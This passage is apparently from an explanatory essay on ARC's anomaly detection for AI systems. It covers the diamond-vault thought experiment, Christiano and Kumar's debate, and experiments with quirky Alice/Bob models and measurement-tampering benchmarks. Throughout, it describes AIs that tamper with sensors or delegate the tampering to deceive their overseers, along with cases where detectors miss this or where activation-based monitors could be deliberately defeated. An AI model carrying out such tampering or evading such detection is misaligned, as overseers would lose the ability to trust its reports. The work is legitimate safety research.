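The repair needs a shared internal variable for the fact that matters, but not a single world model. The predictor could forecast the weather, the guards' movements and the lights with unrelated routines that contradict one another, as long as both sensor forecasts depend on $S$. Nobody has to find or name $S$, and a bundle of variables might replace it. For example, in a predictor that simulates physics, a successful defence leaves the same atoms in place, and these atoms affect both the light that reaches the camera and the weight on the plate.

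Christiano told another reader of the Alignment Research Center's post that he was happy to assume a model "as mismatched and weird as possible", provided that it predicts stable diamonds. The predictor with separate routines meets that condition, and the repair fails on it. At least the detector's error is to reject a good plan rather than accept a theft.

Even in the predictor with the shared variable, the wall avoids setting off an alarm only if the detector treats the link from $S$ to the covariance as one piece. If a sub-explanation could keep the part of that link that comes from quiet nights and drop the part that comes from walls, the wall would set off an alarm here too. Treating the link as one piece is natural because the later computation uses only the value of $S$, not the reason for it, but whether an explanation must do so depends on which sub-explanations the method allows.

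### More sensors, or a common cause in the input

One reply is to add sensors, which would help narrow down the common cause. The Alignment Research Center notes that the real world offers a much richer set of relationships than a camera and a plate. With only those two sensors, the nearest common cause of the readings is that something on the plate looks and weighs like the diamond, which is also true of a good replica. The repaired detector might therefore accept a replica that the original one would have flagged. A third sensor that measures hardness would rule out glass replicas.

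More sensors might also make training more likely to produce a shared variable. Suppose there are 20 ways to keep the diamond safe and ten sensors. Separate routines need about 200 rules, one for each pairing of a way with a sensor, while a shared variable needs about 30, with 20 to set it and ten to read it. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour the shared variable. But a large network can fit 200 rules, so training might still produce separate routines, and additional sensors would then only add more of them. ARC wants a method that works however training turns out.

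The Alignment Research Center suggested a toy world for studying this. A robot moves around a grid and pushes rocks, a diamond sits on a plate that measures weight, and two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A good plan traps the robber, while a bad one pushes diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an equally heavy object onto the plate. The Center expected that the model would probably have to predict more than the sensor readings, such as the full state of the grid, to learn how this world works. This suggests that training on sensor readings alone may do little to make a model represent the diamond.

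Additional sensors can also be tampered with. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers checking a suspicious plan by running further experiments, but notes that someone may have tampered with the sensors that record the results, in a way that no sequence of actions can fix. The equipment that carries out the experiments may also be compromised, so that people see something quite different from what the AI proposed.

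New sensors also need new trusted examples. Filan asked whether the detector would flag harmless improvements, such as making electronics more reliable or helping the people who watch the cameras concentrate. Xu wasn't sure, but his fallback is for people to design all upgrades themselves and make them slowly. If they add a sixth camera to five old ones, the AI ignores it at first. They then use the five old cameras to help label a new trusted set that covers all six, and start again with that set. This works only if people don't replace all the cameras at once.

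Another reply is to look for the common cause in the input. In the predictor with separate routines, levers 1, 2 and 3 affect both forecasts, whereas levers 4 and 5 affect one each. A detector that accepted any agreement coming from a shared part of the input would accept the wall and reject the tampering. But if a sixth lever hired a crew to fake both readings, that tampering would also have a shared cause in the input, and the detector would accept it. The repair as the Center described it would flag the sixth lever, because the lever's link to the covariance explained nothing on the trusted nights, but it also flags the wall for the same reason.

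In a related objection, Filan argued that if a competent AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, they probably will, so its intention is a common cause of both readings. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed, because wanting something doesn't make it happen. The AI's plan still has to interfere with one sensor and then with the other. He called this area confusing and thought it simpler to consider a predictor with no aims of its own. His reply works best when the predictor models each step of the interference. If it had learned a shortcut from "the AI wants this" to both readings, and the shortcut also worked on the trusted nights, the detector might have to keep it and would then miss tampering.

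### Taking away part of a plan

Matolcsi describes a later proposal from ARC, and thinks the two-sensor repair was its precursor. The proposal uses the predictor to forecast what would happen if only part of a plan were carried out, and rejects the plan if any part makes the sensors disagree. It relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If the AI protects the diamond honestly and we remove half of its actions, the robber may succeed, but the sensors will still agree. If the AI has tampered with two cameras and we remove the actions that affect one of them, one camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal.

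The plan that builds the wall uses three levers, so it has eight subsets, counting the full plan and the empty one. The full plan keeps the diamond safe and the other seven lose it, but the camera and the plate agree in all eight. The tampering plan has four subsets, and the camera and the plate disagree in the two that contain only one lever. Because this test uses only forecasts, it gives the same result for both predictors above. The wall plan passes even when the predictor has no variable for "safe".

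Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has four doubts. First, nobody has said how to do it, or why heuristic explanations would help. If the plan were in English, researchers could delete half the sentences. If the AI wrote it in a code that people can't read, they could still delete pieces of the code or add noise to the AI's activations, and watch for sensors that disagree. He supports such experiments but doesn't see how they belong to ARC's agenda. As he understands it, ARC hoped that a good explanation would offer a more principled way to remove parts, but as far as he knows, nobody worked out how.

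He worries less about computing time. A plan with 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to check one by one, but he expects that some efficient search could replace checking them all. Removing one step at a time would take only 100 forecasts and would expose any tampering in which a single step affects only one of the sensors. It would miss a plan that tampered with each sensor twice, since removing either step would leave the other in place.

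The AI could also delegate the tampering by hiring people or building another AI. Removing some of its actions will then tend to make the whole scheme succeed or fail, as with the sixth lever. To make the readings disagree, we would have to remove part of the *explanation*, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera", and keep the rest. Matolcsi never understood how this would work, for the reasons he gave about deleting facts such as gravity. The earlier repair has an advantage here because it can drop the link between tampering and agreement even when a single action causes both false readings. But it can distinguish such tampering from an honest defence only if the predictor has the shared variable.

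Matolcsi's last doubt concerns robbers who tamper with the sensors. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and feed both cameras a false image of it, and the AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If we remove the actions that protect the diamond and one camera, the robber takes the diamond, the unprotected camera still shows it, and the other shows an empty pedestal. The honest plan therefore fails the test. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. A plan that repaired two broken sensors could fail in the same way, because doing only half of the repairs would leave one sensor working and one broken. He considers this fairly serious, but he worries more that nobody knows how to implement the proposal.

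If someone did implement the test, it would seem to need only coherent predictions, not coherent beliefs. An accurate predictor's forecasts agree after an honest plan because the diamond is either there or not, however the predictor arrives at them. But the test uses forecasts for fragments of plans, which nobody would carry out and which may never have appeared in training, so the forecasts may not be accurate.

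Suppose levers 1 and 2 are on and lever 3 is off, so the wall is unfinished, and the predictor has never encountered this combination. A predictor with a shared variable may wrongly predict that the diamond is safe, but then both of its sensor forecasts are wrong and still agree. In a predictor with separate routines, the camera routine might treat the wall as finished while the plate routine treats it as missing. The forecasts would then disagree, and the detector would reject an honest plan. To avoid this, a predictor without a shared variable would have to forecast each sensor correctly even for plans that make no sense.

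## Anomaly detectors tested on language models

The proposed fixes for false alarms need an explanation that a program can break into parts, and nobody can yet produce one for a trained language model. Experimenters have therefore tested a cruder kind of detector. They run a model on trusted inputs, record some of its internal values, and fit a statistical description to them. They score each new input by how far its values lie from that description. Erik Jenner and his collaborators proposed a programme of such experiments in a LessWrong post. They acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and hope that a standard collection of test problems can partly make up for the lack of one.

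### Distance from the trusted inputs

The recorded numbers are usually activations, the values that the network's internal units take on a given input. The detector calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over the trusted inputs. A new input with activations $x$ then gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

This measures distance relative to how much the activations usually vary and accounts for their correlations. Suppose two units in the vault's predictor each have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted nights, with a correlation of 0.9. On a new night, the distance is about 2.1 if both equal 2, but about 8.9 if one equals 2 and the other −2, although neither value is more unusual on its own.

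The score therefore rises when the usual relation between units does not hold. But these covariances are estimated from samples, whereas ARC wants to derive them from the weights. The score also doesn't measure whether an unusual activation affects the output.

Another common score, the local outlier factor, compares the density of trusted inputs around the new input with the density around its nearest neighbours. It suits trusted inputs that form several clusters, as they might if a model has several normal mechanisms.

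Experimenters usually judge a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have a high rate of false alarms. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that catches 90% of the anomalies then flags about 15% of normal inputs, and one that catches 99% flags half of the normal inputs.

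### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. In one set, the model judges whether a sum is right, and with "Bob" in the prompt it learns to accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one. In another, it judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and the Bob answers depend only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". They trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

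They first tried to recover the correct answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations of one layer. They trained the probes on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. This resembles the problem of training an honest reporter, because the correct answer and the model's own answer are nearly always the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to track either.

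In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer, even when the model gave the wrong one. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

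The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them when transferred from Alice's prompts to Bob's, and 75% when the questions were also harder. In the harder test, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79.

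They also built an anomaly detector from the probes. For each question, it calculated the Mahalanobis distance of the combined probe outputs from all layers to those on Alice's easy questions. They tested how well this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. With the best probes, the AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 1 on nearly all the sets where the model had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob. A plausible reason is that on Bob's prompts the middle layers point to the correct answer and the last layers to the wrong one, so the layers agree less than usual.

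But a detector can get a perfect score much more simply by checking whether "Alice" is missing, because "Bob" never appears in the trusted prompts.

### More names, more detectors and a second model

EleutherAI, the research group that had led the work on quirky models, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*). The trusted prompts combined easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts combined hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. On Mistral 7B, this change made a standard detector worse, or at least no better, on every set of questions except modular addition. The original detector had evidently benefited from the fixed names.

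Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of features on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. Besides activations, they used attributions. An attribution estimates how much replacing a component's activation, for example with its average, would shift the model's output toward "yes" or "no". Attributions are closer than activations to the idea of a reason, because they measure what the output depends on. They also used features from sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as combinations of a few entries in a large learned dictionary. With these, they counted how many entries were active that had never been active on trusted inputs.

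Two other methods did badly. One repeated the question after mentioning a possible answer and measured how much the model's answer changed. On Mistral, this was no better than guessing. The other, a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, averaged 0.64.

The detectors were tested in two settings. An online detector learns only from trusted inputs and has to recognise an anomaly the first time it occurs. An offline detector also has the unlabelled test inputs, so it can look for ways they vary more than trusted inputs do. The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations by the trusted covariance. It then finds the direction in which the test inputs still vary most and combines the distance in that direction with the Mahalanobis distance.

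On Mistral, quantum entropy, an offline detector, had an average AUROC of 0.94, while the best online detector in EleutherAI's update reached 0.87. On Llama, the best averages were 0.79 offline and 0.76 online. A detector meant to stop a model's first betrayal would have to work online. The offline advantage may depend on the test, because every Bob-like prompt in a set uses the same faulty rule. EleutherAI notes that if each anomaly were of a new kind, collecting more of them might not improve detection.

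The results differ widely between sets of questions, which the averages don't show. The table gives the mean AUROC over the detectors tried and, after the slash, the best result.

| Question | Rule behind the Bob-like answers | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Is this sum right? | Raise the first digit of the true sum by one | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
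| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | Does it appear in the accompanying text? | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

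The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, with means from 0.86 to 0.97 across five kinds of question. The detectors for Llama were usually close to guessing on the other questions. Some of these failures don't count against the detectors, because Johnston and colleagues report that Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on the science and hemisphere questions (and, in one of their two lists, on the implication questions). But Llama had learned to do so on the city population and review questions, and the detectors did poorly there too.

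The science questions had a separate flaw. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. This extreme and unintended shift between the trusted set and the test may have hidden any difference between the two ways of answering.

The choice of features could also matter a lot. For Mistral on the questions about implication, the Mahalanobis distance of activations gave an AUROC of only 0.57, while the best attribution methods exceeded 0.9. Activations did better on most other sets. Simple combinations of the two did not noticeably improve the average, and choosing between them for each task would require labelled anomalies, which a real detector wouldn't have.

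Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful for low-stakes applications but need considerable improvement before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones. They also ask whether detection gets harder as models are trained on more text, but comparing two models isn't enough to answer that.

### A different reason or only a different input

Most of the detectors that use activations made nearly the same distinctions. Across question sets and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count of new dictionary entries, but only 0.60 with those for an attribution method. Success also depended closely on the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and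 few did badly when it was above 0.1.

The detectors work when the two kinds of prompt produce clearly separate clusters of activations. The clusters might be separate because the model uses a different rule to answer, or because the prompts contain different kinds of names. Adding more names reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. During training the model had to learn which names are Bob-like, so it probably represents that distinction whether or not it uses the faulty rule.

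One result suggests that detectors do pick up such differences in the input. Mistral failed to learn the quirk for modular addition, so it answered Bob-like and Alice-like prompts in much the same way. Yet a detector using activations and the local outlier factor separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The model may have reached its answers somewhat differently for the two kinds of prompt, but this had little effect on the answers themselves. With reviews, by contrast, the model learned the quirk well and the detectors mostly missed it.

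The experiments already control for difficulty by comparing hard questions with hard questions, so difficulty alone can't produce a high AUROC. But it could still cause false alarms. Suppose trusted inputs score around 10, Alice's hard questions, which are normal, around 30, and Bob's, which are anomalous, around 50. The AUROC is then 1, but a threshold set just above the trusted scores flags all the hard questions, including Alice's. EleutherAI's plots for the population questions show a shift of this kind. One direction in the activations separates normal from anomalous prompts, and another separates the easy trusted prompts from the hard normal ones. Mallen and colleagues had also warned that choosing a threshold might be difficult in these circumstances.

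The other control uses questions on which Bob's rule happens to give the correct answer. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.93 on these questions and 0.96 on those where Bob's answer differs from the correct one, so the detector was not just responding to wrong answers. But the names differ here too, so this control doesn't show whether the detector responded to a new route to the answer or to a new name.

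A better control would keep the difference in names but remove the difference in reasons. One could train a comparison model to always answer correctly but add a full stop after Bob-like names. It would have to distinguish the names but would have no faulty rule for answering the question. If the detector separated the two groups of prompts just as well in this model, its success on the quirky model would be poor evidence that it had found a different reason for the answer. Training the comparison model to ignore names would be a weaker test, because the model might then not distinguish them at all.

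Another test would keep the prompt fixed and change how the model reaches its answer. EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated the effect of copying internal values from one to the other. A single connection between two of Mistral's last layers appeared to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's answers on several sets of questions. This method needs known anomalies, so it can't serve as a detector, but it could check one. If copying the Alice value into a Bob prompt restores the correct answer, a detector that measures the reason for the answer should give a lower score afterwards. A detector that reads only earlier layers would give the same score, because a change near the end of the network can't affect those layers. Such a detector measures at most the conditions that lead the model to switch.

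### False measurements of a diamond

The test closest to the vault is one of four in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). It consists of short Python programs in which a list called "vault" starts out containing a diamond. A protector and a robber then carry out several actions. At the end, three measurements check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, and other lines of code make the shine and description measurements come out as if the diamond were still there.

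Roger and colleagues trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements, and it predicted them well. The trusted set had 5,000 programs, built from simple actions that never make all the measurements look good once the diamond is gone. Another 20,000 programs also used more complicated actions, and in 10% of them every measurement looked good although the diamond was missing. The task was to tell these apart from programs in which the diamond was still there, without labels for the complicated programs.

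As in the vault, a method fails if it flags every unfamiliar way of keeping the diamond safe. To help avoid this, methods may learn from the complicated programs and their measurements. The most successful approach overall uses failed tampering, where a program fools two measurements but not the third, so the measurements disagree. It trains a probe to recognise the activations on such programs, then applies the probe to programs where all the measurements look good. Another method, the closest to a distance-based score, takes programs whose measurements look good and trains a probe to tell the trusted ones from the untrusted ones, in the hope that the tampered programs will look the strangest.

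A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, assumes that the predictor first computes whether the diamond is present and then uses this shared internal variable for all the measurements, while any tricks affect the measurements separately. The method leaves part of the untrusted data out of one stage of training, which is meant to make the prediction depend on the shared variable and ignore the tricks.

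On the diamond programs, these three methods and a fourth beat the simple baselines. The margin is less clear, because according to the paper's results section none came close to a probe trained on the true labels, while in its discussion they are described as almost matching it. In a second test, an AI in a story plans either to make a profit or to deceive its auditors. The probes beat the baselines, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. In a third test, which used artificial questions about edited texts, the probe for failed tampering helped somewhat.

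In the last test, the task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its test cases, and no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues suggest that a predictor could check only the lines of code that each test case runs, without determining whether the whole program is correct. It would then resemble the vault predictor that has a separate routine for each sensor, and there would be no shared variable for a method to find. This might explain the failure, but so might the model's poor performance at predicting the test results.

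The evaluation on diamonds also excludes a difficult kind of program, in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. For example, someone might disable the hardness check while the diamond stays where it is. Such programs made up half of those generated. In an appendix, the paper concedes that looking for traces of failed tampering can't distinguish a successful deception from an AI that protects honest sensors against someone else's interference. ARC's proposal to remove parts of a plan has the same weakness.

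Deliberate effort can also defeat detectors that read activations, and Roger and colleagues did not test their methods against it.

### Shared answers and planted reasons

The probes on the quirky models provide the best evidence here for a shared internal variable. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts often still indicates the correct answer on Bob's, so the model seems to represent that answer similarly in both. The correct answer is also nearly as easy to read when the model is about to answer wrongly. A last-layer probe trained with the correct labels scored 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's.

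However, a probe shows only that activations contain some information, while a shared variable must also affect several predictions. Mallen and colleagues did find that changing activations along the direction used by one type of probe affected the output much more than changing them along the directions used by two others. For sums, Bob's rule starts from the true sum, so the model may well use the same calculation for both names.

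The wording of the prompts and the way the probe is trained also affect how easy it is to find the shared answer. On Mistral, two methods that learn without answer labels recovered 59% and 67% of the gap when the questions used a single format, but almost none of it when the formats were mixed. The methods trained on labels mostly maintained their performance.

None of this is evidence of a single world model. Each quirky model was trained on one kind of question, and the training rewarded correct answers for Alice. A model could represent whether a sum is right in the same way for Alice and Bob without having anything that connects sums to cities or diamonds.

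Detectors that use raw activations don't need a shared variable. The activations of any model have a mean and a covariance on the trusted set, even if the model is made of unrelated routines. But because these statistics can be computed for any model, they don't show which differences matter. The first detector for quirky models, by contrast, was built from probes for the right answer.

Some later work has returned to eliciting what models know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared neither in its training data nor in its prompt. They could recover the word by analysing the model's internals, but also by methods that used only its outputs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality within a model to report on the model's internal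 states, and *MechELK* (2026) still includes quirky models among its benchmarks. All these methods aim to find out something the model knows, so even complete success would not show that a detector can work without the idea of model knowledge.

Quirky models also make detection easier, because training gives them two clear ways of answering and a name that selects between them. To score highly on arithmetic, a detector only had to detect that the model had switched to Bob's way of answering, so the high scores don't show that detectors can handle the many partial rules behind ordinary addition.

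Jenner and his collaborators suggest testing detectors on distinct mechanisms that are present in ordinary pretrained models. They also point out that a scheming model, unlike a model with a planted quirk, would turn on people without having been trained to do so. Their main worry is that every benchmark with known answers may be a poor stand-in for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether this is so. Experimenters know which inputs are anomalous for a planted quirk because they chose the rule and the names, but for natural behaviour they would first have to decide which differences in computation count as different reasons.

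## Whether "the normal reason" means "what the model believes"

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center listed natural behaviours for such experiments and described most of the competing reasons by what the model thinks. In one pair, a language model either doesn't know an answer or thinks a character in its text doesn't know it. In another, it either thinks the character is scared or thinks the character is excited. Xu spoke similarly about the vault in his interview with Filan, where he hoped to define all the mechanisms from the AI's perspective.

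Describing the normal reason as what the model believes may only be a convenient way to label differences in computation. A detector could then find those differences even in a model that has no beliefs. But if the description is essential, anomaly detection has the same difficulty as training an honest reporter, because someone would have to work out what the model believes before deciding which reason is normal.

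### Two explanations of the same forecast

Ramana Kumar raised this problem in the comments under the Center's post. He compared two explanations of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on the trusted nights. One, which he called φ, is that there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor has a human-like model of the world. The other, π, traces how the inputs lead to the forecasts through the network's weights. It uses whatever concepts make sense of that network and barely refers to real diamonds. A detector can only check π, even though φ is the explanation people care about.

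Kumar worried that π might still hold on a night when φ fails. Part of the network might behave like a belief in object permanence on the trusted nights but not on stranger ones. Or the predictor might have an alien concept that covers both diamonds and things people would never call diamonds. He asked whether the method assumes that the explanation is basically in terms of a world model, and that people can tell whether that model is good.

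Christiano answered that he didn't "expect our ML systems to be world models or simulation engines", and didn't expect explanations to use human concepts either. He also denied that φ is the right kind of explanation. A heuristic argument has to cover which activations are correlated and why this produces human-like forecasts, not just the claim that the predictor works.

He answered the main worry with the rule about sub-explanations: it is enough for a single part of π to cover the trusted nights but not the theft. He asked for a concrete case where every part that covers the trusted nights also covers the theft. The case would have to specify what happens in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuit and explanation naturally cover both this event and a diamond that stays put. It could use fictional physics, but he couldn't find such a case and tentatively thought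 none exists.

Such a case is hard to construct. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica, and the predictor has no concept of a diamond, only of a clear, hard stone of a certain shape. That concept applies both before and after the swap. But on trusted nights the stone is there at midnight because it was there a minute earlier, whereas tonight it is there because the robber put it there. If the predictor works out the robber's movements to make its forecast, an explanation that includes only the first of these causes covers the trusted nights but not tonight, even though the predictor has no concept of a diamond.

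Christiano set aside cases where the predictor is wrong and the camera later shows an empty pedestal, because developers can train the predictor on the new footage. That leaves predictors that predict the footage correctly without working out what happened. For example, a predictor that copies the last frame handles a photograph placed in front of the lens the same way it handles an ordinary night. Every part of the explanation π still applies, even though the diamond is gone. A defender of the method has to say that this predictor doesn't know about the theft.

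### The charge of circularity

Kumar also objected that the approach can't be falsified. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond and knows the diamond is unsafe, while the usual explanation still applies. But if the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe, the usual explanation is already ruled out. It seemed to him that ARC had defined "the predictor knows P" to mean that some explanation of its outputs starts from P in the predictor's world model. ARC could then declare the problem solved, because one can search for explanations and compare them.

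Christiano replied that several steps of the plan could fail in ordinary ways, since there may be no suitable notion of explanation or no efficient way to find explanations. He agreed that the plan also depends on a "fuzzier philosophical claim" connecting explanations with knowledge. The claim is that if all the small heuristic arguments that account for a model's training behaviour also cover a new input, the model is unaware of anything odd about that input.

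In the terms of the threshold rule, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of sub-explanations that explain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set. The claim is then

$$\text{every } S\in\mathcal{S}\text{ applies to }x\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the model does not know that anything is wrong on }x.$$

Equivalently, if the model knows that something is wrong, at least one of these sub-explanations fails. But a failure doesn't imply that the model knows of a problem, since a harmless new kind of drill could also make a sub-explanation fail.

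The detector computes only the left side of this formula. The model's knowledge matters when people decide what to infer from a night that the detector has passed as normal. They can conclude that the diamond is safe only if they also assume that the model would have known about a theft.

Whether the claim is circular depends on what "know" means. If a model knows whatever its explanations start from, the claim is true by definition and gives people no reason to trust the detector. But in a discussion of the original problem, Christiano wanted to say that a model knows the value of a quantity when it behaves differently depending on that value in order to get a lower loss (a better score in training). He admitted that this isn't well defined, and called it the main way in which eliciting latent knowledge isn't well defined. This description doesn't refer to heuristic explanations, so the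 claim could be false under it.

He proposed looking for cases where the model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. If ARC solves the concrete problems, researchers could also test the detector on backdoors and other known differences. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the detector catches real tampering, but he thought it would be stronger evidence than most approaches to alignment can offer.

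Christiano also suggested dropping the word "know", which he called "just an intuitive waypoint". One could look directly for a plausible case where training produces a model that pursues a coherent and complex plan to tamper with the sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the normal reason. This avoids the circularity but requires the method to handle more cases. The Fermat primality test isn't a counterexample to the original claim, because it doesn't seem to know that 561 is composite. The version without "know" can't exclude cases on those grounds, since a search that relies on a predictor that lacks such knowledge can still find a harmful plan.

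Kumar's objection therefore doesn't show that the method is empty, and nobody can yet produce a decisive counterexample to the method. Christiano compared the situation to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to evaluate without knowing how the first one went.

### A model whose parts disagree

The claim refers to what "the model" knows, which is clear enough if the model has one account of events. Suppose instead that the predictor has one routine for the vault camera, which copies the last frame, and another for a camera at the back gate, which tracks people, tools and vehicles.

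Tonight a robber puts a photograph in front of the vault camera and takes the diamond. The gate routine infers that the diamond is in a van and so correctly forecasts that the van will leave in a hurry. The vault routine forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, as it always does when the last frame showed one. People rate only the vault footage, so they apply the detector only to that forecast. Every sub-explanation that covers the trusted nights also applies tonight, so the detector does not flag the night as anomalous.

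By Christiano's description of knowledge, this model knows that the diamond is gone, because it uses that fact to improve one of its forecasts. The claim is therefore false of the model as a whole, though true of the vault routine, which has no information about the theft. An honest reporter with access to the whole predictor could have found the answer in the gate routine, so here the detector misses something that the original problem required.

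Christiano might treat this as a borderline case. He has said he would rather concentrate on cases where the model obviously knows, and return to complicated ones once a method works in all the obvious cases. But the gate routine's knowledge of the theft is fairly obvious. It is unclear whether a fact counts as known to the model when the computation behind the relevant forecast doesn't use it.

One could apply the detector to every forecast. The gate forecast would then set off an alarm, because the van leaves for a reason that never came up on the trusted nights. In principle this would cover all knowledge that affects any output. But each extra forecast adds false alarms. If each of 100 forecasts had an independent 1% chance of a harmless novelty on an ordinary night, about 63% of ordinary nights would have at least one false alarm. People would also have to work out whether an anomaly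 at the gate has anything to do with the diamond.

Routines can also conflict within one forecast. Suppose two routines contribute equally to the forecast for the vault camera. One copies the last frame, while the other tracks the diamond and computes what the camera will receive from it. On the night of the photograph, the copying routine works as usual, but the tracking routine attributes the picture to the photograph. The normal reasons explain half of the forecast, so the score is about 0.5. An alarm that goes off below 0.6 would catch the theft, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would not. If nine routines out of ten copied the last frame, the score would be about 0.9.

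For such a model, whether the normal explanation applies is a matter of degree, and perhaps whether the model knows about the theft is too. Losing the diamond is just as harmful even if only a tenth of the model's computation represents the theft.

### Standards for belief

If belief is a matter of degree, we can say how belief-like a normal reason has to be. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the standards for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

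Use is the standard closest to the idea of a reason. The preprint *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) defines it as requiring that the model tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output. A normal reason must also affect the output, or it wouldn't explain anything, but it doesn't have to play the role of a belief. The routine that copies the last frame is a normal reason for the forecast, though it doesn't encode a belief about the diamond. The gate routine's record of the theft does play the role of a belief, but in producing a different forecast.

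Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions we would expect the model to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this with the principle of charity, the philosophical idea that we can only begin to interpret someone by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. The trusted set plays a similar role in anomaly detection. People choose nights on which a good picture and a safe diamond go together, so on those nights the mechanism behind the picture tracks whether the diamond is safe, whether or not anything in it represents a diamond.

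But accuracy on a limited set of examples can be misleading. Many properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any set of questions researchers can use. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had learned to separate true sentences from false ones. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A normal mechanism may likewise have followed the diamond only by coincidence. If the mechanism changes when the coincidence ends, the detector can detect the change, which a probe for truth isn't designed to do. If the mechanism stays the same, as with the copied frame, the detector has no advantage over such a probe.

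Coherence requires that beliefs be roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein say one benefit of coherence is that we can understand the model as seeing the world in "(roughly) one way". This resembles the assumption of a single world model but is weaker. The basic detector doesn't require coherence, because the explanation of one forecast doesn't have to agree with the explanation of another. We can apply the detector to either the vault routine or the gate routine, even though the two contradict each other. A measure of coherence would have revealed this contradiction, which the detector missed. The repair for good outcomes reached in new ways needs something closer to coherence, because it relies on a shared variable.

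Uniformity requires the representation to be consistent across subjects. How uniform it looks depends on the technique used to read it. If one technique works for many subjects, the representation counts as highly uniform even when the model stores different sentences at different layers. Anomaly detection requires much less, only that the mechanism be recognisably the same on the trusted nights and tonight. Each behaviour can have its own explanation.

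A normal reason must therefore meet part of the standard of use, and the trusted set gives it a limited kind of accuracy. It needs little uniformity and, in the basic version of the method, no coherence. Recent evidence suggests that language models have the most trouble with coherence. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) used probes to test models against the same four standards. Large models distinguished truth from falsehood well, and pushing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

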